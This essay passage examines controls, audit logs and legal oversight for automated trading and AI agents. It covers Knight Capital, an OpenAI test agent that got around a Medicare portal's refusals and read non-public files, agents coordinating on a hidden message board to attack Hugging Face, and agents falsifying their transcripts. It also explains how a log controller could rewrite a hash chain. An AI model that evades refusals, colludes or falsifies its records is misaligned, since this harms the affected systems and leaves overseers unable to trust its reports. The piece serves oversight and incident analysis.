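Knight's unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the account to the router. If the positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed that limit within the first second. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool sent no alerts, didn't display the limits, showed trades only after they had happened and fell behind when trading was heavy.

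The SEC believes that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That is probably right, but a firm-wide limit would have been more useful because it would have stopped the orders whatever their cause. Knight had already missed a chance to see the need for one. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate prices. Knight fixed that system but did not consider how to stop bad orders from its other systems.

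The certificate did little good either. The chief executive signed it in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and he believed he was certifying compliance. Correct wording would not have changed how the router behaved. A signature makes someone answerable for the controls, but its value as evidence that they work depends on how they were tested.

The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The consultant had to agree not to work for Knight in any other role until two years after the review, and Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval. Few organisations that use AI agents have a reviewer they can't dismiss without outside approval.

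### Cancelling every order at once

The European Union requires an emergency cut-off as well as advance checks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets standards for firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every venue where it trades. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

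ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have their own cut-off. They can use it when a member asks because a technical fault prevents the member from deleting its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. Venues need a separate cut-off because a firm's own may fail along with the rest of its systems. Similarly, Salesforce could disconnect Drift without relying on Salesloft.

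Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight. It would not have reversed the millions of trades already made, and the router would have kept sending new orders until someone disconnected it. The duty to trace each order to an algorithm might have helped more, because the account that received the unwanted shares also held positions from other sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions were coming from.

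### Deciding to stop

Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The people who saw the positions didn't know what was causing them, and those looking for the cause left the router running.

Stopping a broker's router does harm even when the alarm is real. Customers' orders go unfilled. A firm that has bought one stock and is about to sell another to offset the risk is left with that risk if it cancels the sale. When a large firm withdraws all its orders, other investors may find fewer buyers and sellers. ESMA therefore recommends gradual procedures that limit market disorder.

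But waiting can cost far more than halting. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Suppose halting a router would cost $5 million in lost business, and finding out whether its orders are faulty takes ten minutes. If they are faulty, waiting those ten minutes would cost $100 million at that rate. Halting first is then better whenever the chance of a fault is above about 5%.

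An engineer may still hesitate to halt trading, because people are more likely to be blamed for an unnecessary halt than for spending ten minutes on a diagnosis. A firm can address this by writing down in advance who may stop the system and what evidence they need, and by accepting that some halts will be mistakes. It can also have software halt trading when losses reach a fixed limit. Knight already did this for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

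At Knight, the old version of the software was the dangerous one, so removing the latest update, a natural first step when a system misbehaves, did not fix the problem. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whichever version was at fault. Similarly, cutting an AI agent off from its tools is a safer first step than restoring an earlier prompt or model.

### Share orders and administrative work

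A share order is easy to limit because it contains a price and a quantity. Software can multiply them and add the result to a running total, as a credential provider does with a shopping budget. It can also compare the orders leaving a system with those that entered it, because child orders should never add up to more shares than the parent order.

Most administrative work offers only rougher measures:

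| Action | What software can count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | Price times quantity | Whether the purchase is sensible |
| Export customer records | Number of records | How sensitive they are |
| Delete storage volumes | Number or size of volumes | Whether the data is live and another copy exists |
| Make someone an administrator | Number of accounts | What the new administrator will do |

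A limit on the number of records exported would have slowed the Drift thieves, who took them in bulk. At PocketOS, even a limit of one deletion a day would not have prevented the damage, because a single deletion caused it.

These counts can't be added together either. A trading firm can add $3 million of one share to $4 million of another and get $7 million at risk, but no common unit covers a deleted disk and 500 exported records. An organisation could assign points to each kind of action and set a daily budget, but the point values would be guesses. Numerical limits therefore suit actions that do harm through their volume. A delay or a second person's approval is more useful where a single action can do serious damage.

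Even in trading, an agent that buys shares because of a false rumour can stay within every threshold. Thousands of agents could also make the same purchase at once, each within its own customer's limit. The market access rule sets limits for each customer and each broker, so it doesn't directly restrict the combined trading of agents at different brokers.

Other parts of the Knight case apply more easily to AI agents. Power Peg was a dangerous, unused function that nobody had removed, much like the forgotten token at PocketOS. A change to an agent's model, prompt or permissions is also a software update, and a second person can check that it has reached every machine.

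### US regulators on AI agents

US financial regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to AI agents instead of writing new ones. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of an annual report from 9 December 2025 (Goodwin, *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI*, 2026), warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. It sets no limits itself, but suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions.

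In January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert) listed six types of AI agent that brokers were starting to explore, including ones that analyse the market, generate a trading strategy and carry out the trades. The post states that it creates no new requirements. Around the same time, the US Treasury published a risk framework for AI in financial services, which *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026) describes as an adaptation of NIST's general framework.

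In a speech on 8 May, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use. He also warned that errors could spread quickly if many firms adopted the same tools.

His principle is easy to apply when a broker builds its own agent. But less than three weeks later, the retail broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect agents from other companies. These agents can then trade shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the agent gets a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts into it. This is a simple and effective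 cap on the agent's spending.

On 23 June a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC 13 questions about such services and requested answers by 31 July. They noted that brokers' disclosures disclaim any control, supervision or auditing of the agents. They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, what liability the agent's developer has, and whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size. A blogger at elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public reply by 13 August, and argued that Atkins's principle breaks down when the broker, the developer and the customer each supply a part, because it isn't clear which of them has "deployed" the agent.

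Under the market access rule, the broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange must apply the financial checks, no matter who built the agent. But those checks don't determine who pays for a foolish trade within the limits.

More detailed rules may still come. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reported in July that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, were developing frameworks for governing AI. But in October, the head of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers told them not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, 2026).

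Four days later, the SEC published its priorities for inspecting firms in the 2027 fiscal year. According to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, examiners will check whether firms' use of AI meets their existing legal duties and matches what they tell investors. A broker that tells customers it doesn't supervise their agents might easily pass the check on what it tells investors. Whether it meets its legal duties depends on whether the law requires it to supervise those agents, which is what Foster and Sherman had asked.

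## Records and disclosure after unauthorised access: the Australian Medicare portal, 2026

The SEC could reconstruct almost minute by minute what Knight's router did, because US brokers must keep records and show them to the regulator. Australian officials had no such account of what an OpenAI agent did on a government website in June 2026. They first learned of it 84 days later, when OpenAI told them.

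The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals such as public spending on medicines. It holds no patient records. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and an agency called Services Australia runs both the scheme and the portal.

### Eighty-four days

OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agent was supposed to use published statistics to answer a research question about spending on skin medicines. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly refused, found a way around the refusals, read non-public files and wrote files to the server.

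Most of the later dates come from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the access, after a review of old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
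| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, about 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
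| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |
| 23 November | A minister releases the emails and messages to parliament at a senator's request |

Information Age puts the access between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. With both dates in Australian time, the delay was 83 days.

OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the access and at least 29 more to report it. It found the access only because it reviewed earlier tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the delay in reporting to "validating and investigating the facts". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that staff had treated the breach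 as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He accepted that a company should notify the affected party even when it knows only some of the facts.

Australian officials caused part of the delay in telling the public. The minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. An organisation whose systems are breached may also want to delay disclosure, at least until it knows what to say.

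The review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The length of the reporting period was still unclear in November. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties.

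That protection matters because a deadline probably has to start when a company discovers an incident. Such a deadline would have shortened the 29 days after discovery but not the 55 days before it, and without some reward for reporting, it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Better monitoring is the remedy for slow discovery. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

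### Two sets of logs and a changed account

OpenAI had records of the agent's run and Services Australia had logs from the portal, but only OpenAI's records led to the breach's discovery. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

Services Australia's security team then checked its own logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI described. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation.

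OpenAI's account changed. On 10 September it wrote in an email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September also said there was no such evidence. On 28 September OpenAI apologised and set out its findings in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). But IT-Online's summary of those findings lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The correction may have come from a closer look at OpenAI's records or from the portal's logs.

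The difference matters because credentials that an outsider has read need to be cancelled, as they did after the Drift thefts, and anyone who relied on the first email had no reason to cancel them. A finding of "no evidence of access" is also only as reliable as the logs behind it. If a server doesn't record which files it sends, its logs will contain no evidence of access even if an outsider read them.

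The government and OpenAI gave different accounts of three other sites the agents had visited. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said on 24 September that the agent had behaved there as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI said that agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian health department and used it to query a reporting system. It could not say how much of that information the department meant to be accessible. OpenAI also said that a New South Wales crime statistics service had returned internal configuration details and logs, and that agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It found no sign that agents had read any individual's medical or criminal records at these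 sites.

Outsiders still can't check much of this account. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law, but there has been no prosecution, so no court has ruled on that claim or examined either side's logs.

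### What three parties could see of the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) attributes these figures to METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do.

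OpenAI could see the most and decided what others saw. It had access to the agents' transcripts, the messages they exchanged, the models and its own infrastructure.

Hugging Face could see the requests that reached its servers and how they responded. Its logs could not contain the message board or the agents' original task, because both were inside OpenAI. From those logs alone, it would have been hard to distinguish a large group of agents interested in a test's scoring system from a human gang seeking data.

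Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent six days at OpenAI without payment from the company. They mostly examined activity from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. They did not review how OpenAI conducted its investigation or establish when the company first knew of the agents' behaviour.

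Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, objected that the investigators could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. In a letter quoted in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Representative Greg Casar complained of "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access. House members had asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI handed over some of them on 31 August.

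METR's work was still useful because without it the public would have only the company's description of the message board. But a visit by invitation differs from an audit that the company has agreed in advance it can't refuse. Casar also noted that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

They also found that agents had looked for ways to change or hide the records of what they did. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had in some places made it appear that they ran different commands from the ones they ran. METR described this falsification as small-scale, but an investigator who reads only the transcripts can't assume that a particular line is true.

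### What a useful record contains

An audit trail has to let someone who wasn't there work out which agent acted, for whom, with what authority, what it asked for, whether the system allowed it and what happened. It should also include attempts that failed. For the Medicare portal, no single log could have held all of this:

| Item | What the portal could record | What OpenAI could record |
|---|---|---|
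| Agent | A network address | The model and the test run |
| Principal | Nobody, since the public doesn't log in | OpenAI and the team running the test |
| Authority | Access to public statistics | The task and any limits on it |
| Request | What arrived at the server | What the agent's software reported sending |
| Decision | Whether the portal allowed it | Whether OpenAI's own controls allowed it |
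| Result | Files read or written | What the agent received |
| Refused attempts | The portal's refusals | Refusals at every site the agent tried |

Records of refused attempts would have been especially useful. Shortly before it turned to the portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A log that kept failed requests as well as successful ones would show that someone had been refused several times and carried on, which is a better reason to raise an alarm than someone reading a file.

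Two logs are easiest to match if each request carries an identifier that both sides record. Otherwise investigators have to match entries by time and address, which gets difficult when clocks differ or many agents share an address.

An investigator can't count on repeating the incident to fill gaps in the record. Participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk reports that NIST may update its guidance on managing logs to cover evidence from AI systems, including where data came from.

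A log that copies every file an agent reads becomes a second store of sensitive data, perhaps with weaker protection than the first. For many purposes, it is enough to record each file's name and size and a hash of its contents.

### Linking each record to the last

An agent or an administrator who can edit a log can remove whatever is embarrassing. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. It uses the same kind of fingerprint that ties an AP2 payment to a basket. The hash *h* of record number *n* covers both that record, *R*, and the hash of the record before it:

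*h*ₙ = hash(*R*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here are three records from the wholesaler's finance agent after a forged invoice led it to try the wrong account. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay account ending 9051: refused | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Pay account ending 2286: allowed | 7c1e | b209 |
| 3 | Bank confirms £3,200 sent | b209 | 4fd3 |

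Suppose someone wants to hide the refused payment and changes the account number in record 1 to 2286. The hash of record 1 changes, say to e85a, but record 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

However, a person who controls the whole log can also recalculate the hashes. After changing record 1, they put its new hash, e85a, into record 2, then calculate a new hash for record 2 and put that into record 3. The chain is then consistent, even though record 1 is false. They could also delete record 3, since the first two records still form a valid chain.

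Somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest hash to detect this. If the wholesaler's accountants received 4fd3 on the day of the payment, the rewritten chain will end in a different value and they will know someone has changed the log. They won't know what the log used to contain, so they also need a copy of the records. The copies must be stored where neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change them. Frequency matters too, because with hourly copies someone could still rewrite up to an hour of records undetected.

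A hash chain also doesn't show whether a record was true to begin with. If an agent reports a command it never ran and its software logs that report, the chain will preserve the false entry just as it would a true one.

### Why the other system's log is better evidence

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane had the agent's written explanation, which was itself generated text. A transcript of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence, but METR found that agents can sometimes falsify those too. Railway's record of the request it received is better still, because the server wrote it when it acted and the agent had no part in writing it.

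In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) also treats the receiving system's log as evidence and the agent's account as only a claim. Parnes co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in companies examining their own logs, but the distinction holds in the Medicare case. OpenAI first reported no evidence of access to credentials, and the portal's logs were the obvious independent check on that report.

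An agent that can write files to the receiving server, as the Medicare agent did, might be able to alter logs stored there. OpenAI reported only a small test file in its September email, but a server should still send its logs to another machine as it writes them. The logs also can't show what the agent was trying to do.

The organisation that keeps a log is not necessarily neutral. Services Australia's ageing portal had a weakness, and the agency described the breach to its minister as "low impact". That may well be right, and Marles also called the impact relatively minor. But an outside reader would want logs from both OpenAI and Services Australia, because they had different things to be embarrassed about.

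Above all, somebody has to read the log. Services Australia's log was presumably the stronger evidence from 19 June onwards, but it had no effect until OpenAI's email arrived.

### The October practices and the people on the receiving end

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while organisations train and test AI agents. The term "control incident" comes from these practices and refers to an agent breaching its operator's limits without anyone directing it to. The practices also define a "near-miss" as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to the National Law Review, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber security incident the system is the target.

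The Medicare breach seems to fit the definition of a control incident, which refers to controls imposed by the agent's operator. OpenAI, the operator, meant the agent to use published statistics, and the agent went beyond that limit. The refusals it got around were Services Australia's, so they are not operator controls. If a developer set no such limit, even implicitly, an agent's intrusion into someone else's system might fall outside the definition.

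Several of the practices concern evidence. Organisations should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that agents cannot access and that are detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. After an incident, organisations should preserve the model, its test environment and records of the actions that their controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one that caused the incident should cross-check them.

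OpenAI's review shows why that last step is needed. The week before the Australian hearing, the company said it was spending over $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, with help from its AI models. People can't read that much, but if the reviewing model shares a blind spot with the agent it is checking, both may treat the same action as harmless.

Parnes argues that the practices leave victims exposed, and cites the 84-day delay. The practices do call for developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' security staff. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the final practice is to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

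Still, the criticism is mostly fair, because the victim receives help only if the developer discovers what happened, recognises it as an incident and chooses to follow voluntary advice. In June, Services Australia needed other measures, such as an alert for repeated refusals followed by a successful request, and logs kept long enough to investigate a warning that came months later. It also needed a way for OpenAI to reach someone who would act sooner than a daily check of a public mailbox allowed.

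Although the practices are voluntary, the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, in which case a victim could cite them in a lawsuit. Companies will then also have to reconcile the advice to preserve evidence with their duties to delete personal data.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that they automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also lists minimum contents for the logs, including when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the result.

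Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. The law that postponed the oversight duties moved these duties to the same dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the Medicare breach, but it may be too short for others. OpenAI told the October hearing that it was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If the review finds an intrusion from that month, an affected website that deletes its logs after six months will have nothing to compare with OpenAI's account.

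These duties probably wouldn't apply to the agent that got into the portal. Looking up health statistics isn't a listed high-risk use, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system's release. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or a copy of the logs held by someone else. Because it applies only to the AI system, it also doesn't require the organisations whose websites and databases the system contacts to keep their own logs.

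## Courts and access to government systems: the US Treasury payments litigation

In February 2025, 19 US states asked a federal court to decide who could access the computer systems that pay most of the US government's bills. The dispute was over access for members of the Treasury's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team, and no AI agent was involved. The case is still useful because a judge from outside the organisation had to decide who could have access and on what conditions. No judge has done this for the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.

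### Sixteen days at the Treasury

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes about 88% of federal payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. Other agencies decide whom to pay. An agency sends the Bureau a payment file, the Bureau checks it for signs of error or fraud, and the agency certifies it before the Bureau pays. The files contain bank account and Social Security numbers.

President Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025 to modernise federal software, and told agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified systems as far as the law allowed. The Treasury's team consisted of Thomas Krause, its leader, who remained chief executive of a software company, and Marko Elez, an engineer. The Treasury Secretary approved a plan that gave the team access to the Bureau's source code and databases for four to six weeks.

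Treasury officials described Elez's access in sworn statements, which Vargas (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, sets out:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Elez joins the Treasury |
| 28 January | He receives a monitored laptop and copies of the source code for three payment systems, which he can edit only in a sandbox |
| 3 February | He gets read-only access to the main payment system's database and files |
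| 5 February | He gets access to the database behind the system agencies use to certify payments |
| 6 February | He resigns |

The Bureau had meant Elez's access of 5 February to be read-only too, but had mistakenly given him permission to change the data. It discovered the error on the day he resigned. He had opened that database only once, with administrators watching. Krause had no access of his own and could only look over the shoulder of someone who did.

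The Bureau's precautions resembled those a careful company might take with an AI agent. It logged what Elez did on the laptop and had tools to block websites and storage devices, though it said only that it could block such devices, not that it had. Elez could take screenshots, and he emailed officials outside the Treasury. At a hearing eight days after he left, the government's lawyer couldn't say whether those emails contained sensitive data. In March the Bureau's security chief, David Ambrose, told the court that in one of them Elez had sent an unencrypted spreadsheet of personal information to two officials at another agency without the required approval.

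The team also helped automate a search for payments that might conflict with the President's order on foreign aid. On 7 February the Bureau flagged four payment files, which the State Department cleared the same day. The Bureau flagged another on 10 February, and the State Department asked it not to make the payment.

### From a ban to a list of conditions

The states sued on 7 February. The next day Judge Paul Engelmayer, who was handling emergency requests, issued a temporary order before the government had responded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, he limited access to Bureau civil servants who needed it for their jobs and had the right clearances and training. Anyone else who had gained access since 20 January had to destroy any copies they had made.

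The order's wording shut out political appointees, including, on the government's reading, the Treasury Secretary. It also threatened access for the contractors and Federal Reserve staff who helped keep the systems running. On 11 February Judge Jeannette Vargas, who had taken over the case, exempted those contractors and staff, along with Senate-confirmed political appointees. An emergency cut-off in software can also stop necessary work.

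On 21 February Vargas replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case continues. It barred everyone connected with DOGE from Treasury systems holding personal or confidential financial data. She found that the states would probably prove the Treasury had acted arbitrarily, because it knew the risks and had rushed the team in without properly addressing them. The government said the President's orders had made the work urgent, but Vargas replied that his order had given agencies 30 days to form their teams.

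The injunction also set out how the Treasury could get it changed, requiring a report by 24 March on the team's training, vetting, safeguards, legal basis for employment and reporting lines. The government submitted 12 sworn statements, and on 11 April the judge allowed a new team member, Ryan Wunderly, access.

She admitted four more people on 27 May, including Krause. The government wanted her to end the injunction, arguing in its *Defendants reply memorandum of law in further support of motion to dissolve* (2025) against giving the court an "ongoing human resources function". Vargas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, agreed that she shouldn't approve each recruit, but held that the states didn't have to rely on the Treasury's promises. From then on, anyone connected with DOGE could enter the systems without her approval if they:

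- had completed the specified training;
- had passed the same vetting as other Treasury staff with that access;
- were subject to the Bureau's safeguards;
- were Treasury employees, hired lawfully;
- reported to Treasury officials, who supervised them.

A court can therefore set conditions for access without ruling on each request, much as a system can issue credentials under a fixed rule. Most of these conditions would need to be adapted for an AI agent. Testing would have to replace vetting, and a course on privacy law would provide little assurance. The last condition is the easiest to apply, because an agency can name the official who supervises an agent and answers for it.

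### The executive's right to direct its staff

The government argued that the President and his appointees run the executive branch, so they may choose its staff and decide which systems those staff use. Krause and Elez were Treasury employees, and the Privacy Act lets an agency's employees see records they need for their work. The government also argued that any future leak was speculative and that giving staff access was not a *final agency action*, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. A court usually has to find such an action before it can review what a federal agency has done. Courthouse News reports that 20 Republican state attorneys general filed a brief opposing the injunction.

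The government's position has a good democratic reason behind it, because voters elect a president to change how agencies work, and a judge who supervises daily management could obstruct that. Vargas acknowledged that a court can't set aside a decision merely because politics influenced it.

The states argued that they had given the Treasury their bank details to receive federal money, and that granting undertrained newcomers broad access made disclosure more likely. They also alleged that the access was a step towards blocking money that Congress had approved.

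The judge rejected most of the states' legal claims. The Privacy Act protects individuals' records, not a state's bank details, and a state can't sue the federal government on behalf of its residents. She found that only the claim that the process was careless was likely to succeed, so the injunction dealt only with access. She refused to stop the Treasury from developing ways to pause payments.

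The injunction limited the executive's power less than the government's argument might suggest. The Treasury could still choose who was on the team and what work it did, as long as the members were trained, vetted and supervised. The members could also refuse an unlawful order or resign, and this check on presidential power might disappear if AI agents did the work.

### Different answers from other courts

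Another federal court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about similar access. In August 2025 the appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and nearby states, ruled two to one against unions that had challenged DOGE's access to data at the Treasury and two other agencies. TRT World's *US court allows Trump's DOGE to access sensitive data* reports that the majority thought the unions hadn't shown how the access would injure them, and that the access probably wasn't a final agency action. The dissenting judge thought the majority had set too high a standard for people seeking temporary protection.

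In April 2025 a judge in Maryland issued an injunction that allowed DOGE staff to see Social Security data only if it was anonymised and they had been trained and vetted. In June the Supreme Court suspended the injunction in an unsigned order, which let the staff use the full records while the case continued. The Treasury injunction interfered less with their work because it already allowed trained and vetted staff to see the full data.

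The Supreme Court did not decide whether the access was lawful. MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* reports that the Fourth Circuit also left the question undecided when it cancelled the injunction in 2026. The Fourth Circuit followed the Supreme Court's lead and held that money or a later order to delete the data might remedy a privacy violation.

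By then the government had corrected its evidence in a January 2026 filing, which disclosed unauthorised data sharing, the use of an unapproved server and the possible exposure of data on about 1,000 people. Judge Toby Heytens, who wrote the majority opinion, called the disclosures "alarming", but the court had to review the injunction on the evidence available in spring 2025. Judge Robert King objected in dissent that earlier rulings had rested on false information. Courts can force an agency to give an account under oath, but they may act on a false account before anyone corrects it.

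The New York case also ended without a final ruling on the access. The government appealed in July 2025, arguing in its *Brief for defendants appellants* (2025) that the states had no right to sue. In their *Brief for state appellees* (2026), the states replied that the appeal had become pointless and described DOGE's disbanding. DOGE's legal mandate expired on 4 July 2026, and Vargas dismissed the case on 23 September.

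The conservative news site RedState's *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (2026) gives the judge's reasons, and Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* confirms the main ones. The claims about access were moot because there was no longer anything for the court to stop. The President had fixed DOGE's expiry date before the states sued, which undercut their suspicion that the government had ended the access to avoid a ruling. The claims about automated flagging failed because flagging a payment for review wasn't the same as withholding it, and the states hadn't alleged that the system had cancelled any payment or frozen one owed to them.

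The Treasury's inspector general had also opened an audit of the payment systems in February 2025. An inspector general can investigate problems that nobody has the right to take to court but, unlike a judge, can only recommend that the Treasury withdraw someone's access.

### What a court needs before it can act

Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI agent pause payments that look wrong. The agent pauses 3,000 payments a day, averaging $60 each, and releases most of them within four days. Judicial review of the agent would require the same things as in the Treasury case, but some would be much harder to provide.

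To sue in a US federal court, a person must have *standing*, which requires a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The states had standing because the systems held their own bank details. A late payment might also count as an injury, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $60, even though the agent is holding up $180,000 of new payments every day. A group lawsuit could combine the claims, but only if people know that their payments were late for the same reason.

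The states challenged the Treasury's plan to give the team access, rather than each file Elez opened. Vargas accepted the plan as a final decision although no formal rule had announced it. People affected by the benefits agent could similarly challenge the agency's decision to let it pause payments. This approach suits agents because one case can cover thousands of actions. But a court that followed the Fourth Circuit might treat the grant of access as management rather than a final decision, and one that followed the September ruling might find each pause too provisional to review. The agent could then delay payments for months without making a decision that anyone can challenge. A legislature could prevent this by requiring agencies to publish a formal decision before they give an agent such authority.

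An agent's log could be more complete than a clerk's memory, and comparing it with copies held elsewhere can reveal tampering. But a judge can't read a million entries, so both sides would need access to the log and experts to examine it. In Arkansas, a state agency replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care with an algorithm. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) reports that officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the algorithm worked. The paper also describes earlier benefits systems that lacked audit trails, which made their decisions hard to challenge.

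The Arkansas system cut an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". That reason is obviously wrong, but an AI agent could give a sensible explanation for an equally bad decision. As with the PocketOS agent's confession, the stated reason may not be the real one. The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* compares this problem with *pretext*, in which officials hide their real reason. A court could instead ask how the agency tested the agent, much as it might accept a thermometer's reading without an explanation of its physics. Such tests would support the decision to use the agent, but they wouldn't show why a particular claimant's payment stopped.

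Under the test for arbitrary action, an agency must have considered the relevant factors and given a reasoned explanation. The test fits a decision to deploy an AI agent fairly well, but it is harder to apply to individual payments, because the agency will look at the overall error rate while each claimant will look at the payment they are owed. If 2% of the AI agent's payment pauses are wrong, 60 people a day have a good complaint, even if human clerks would have made twice as many mistakes.

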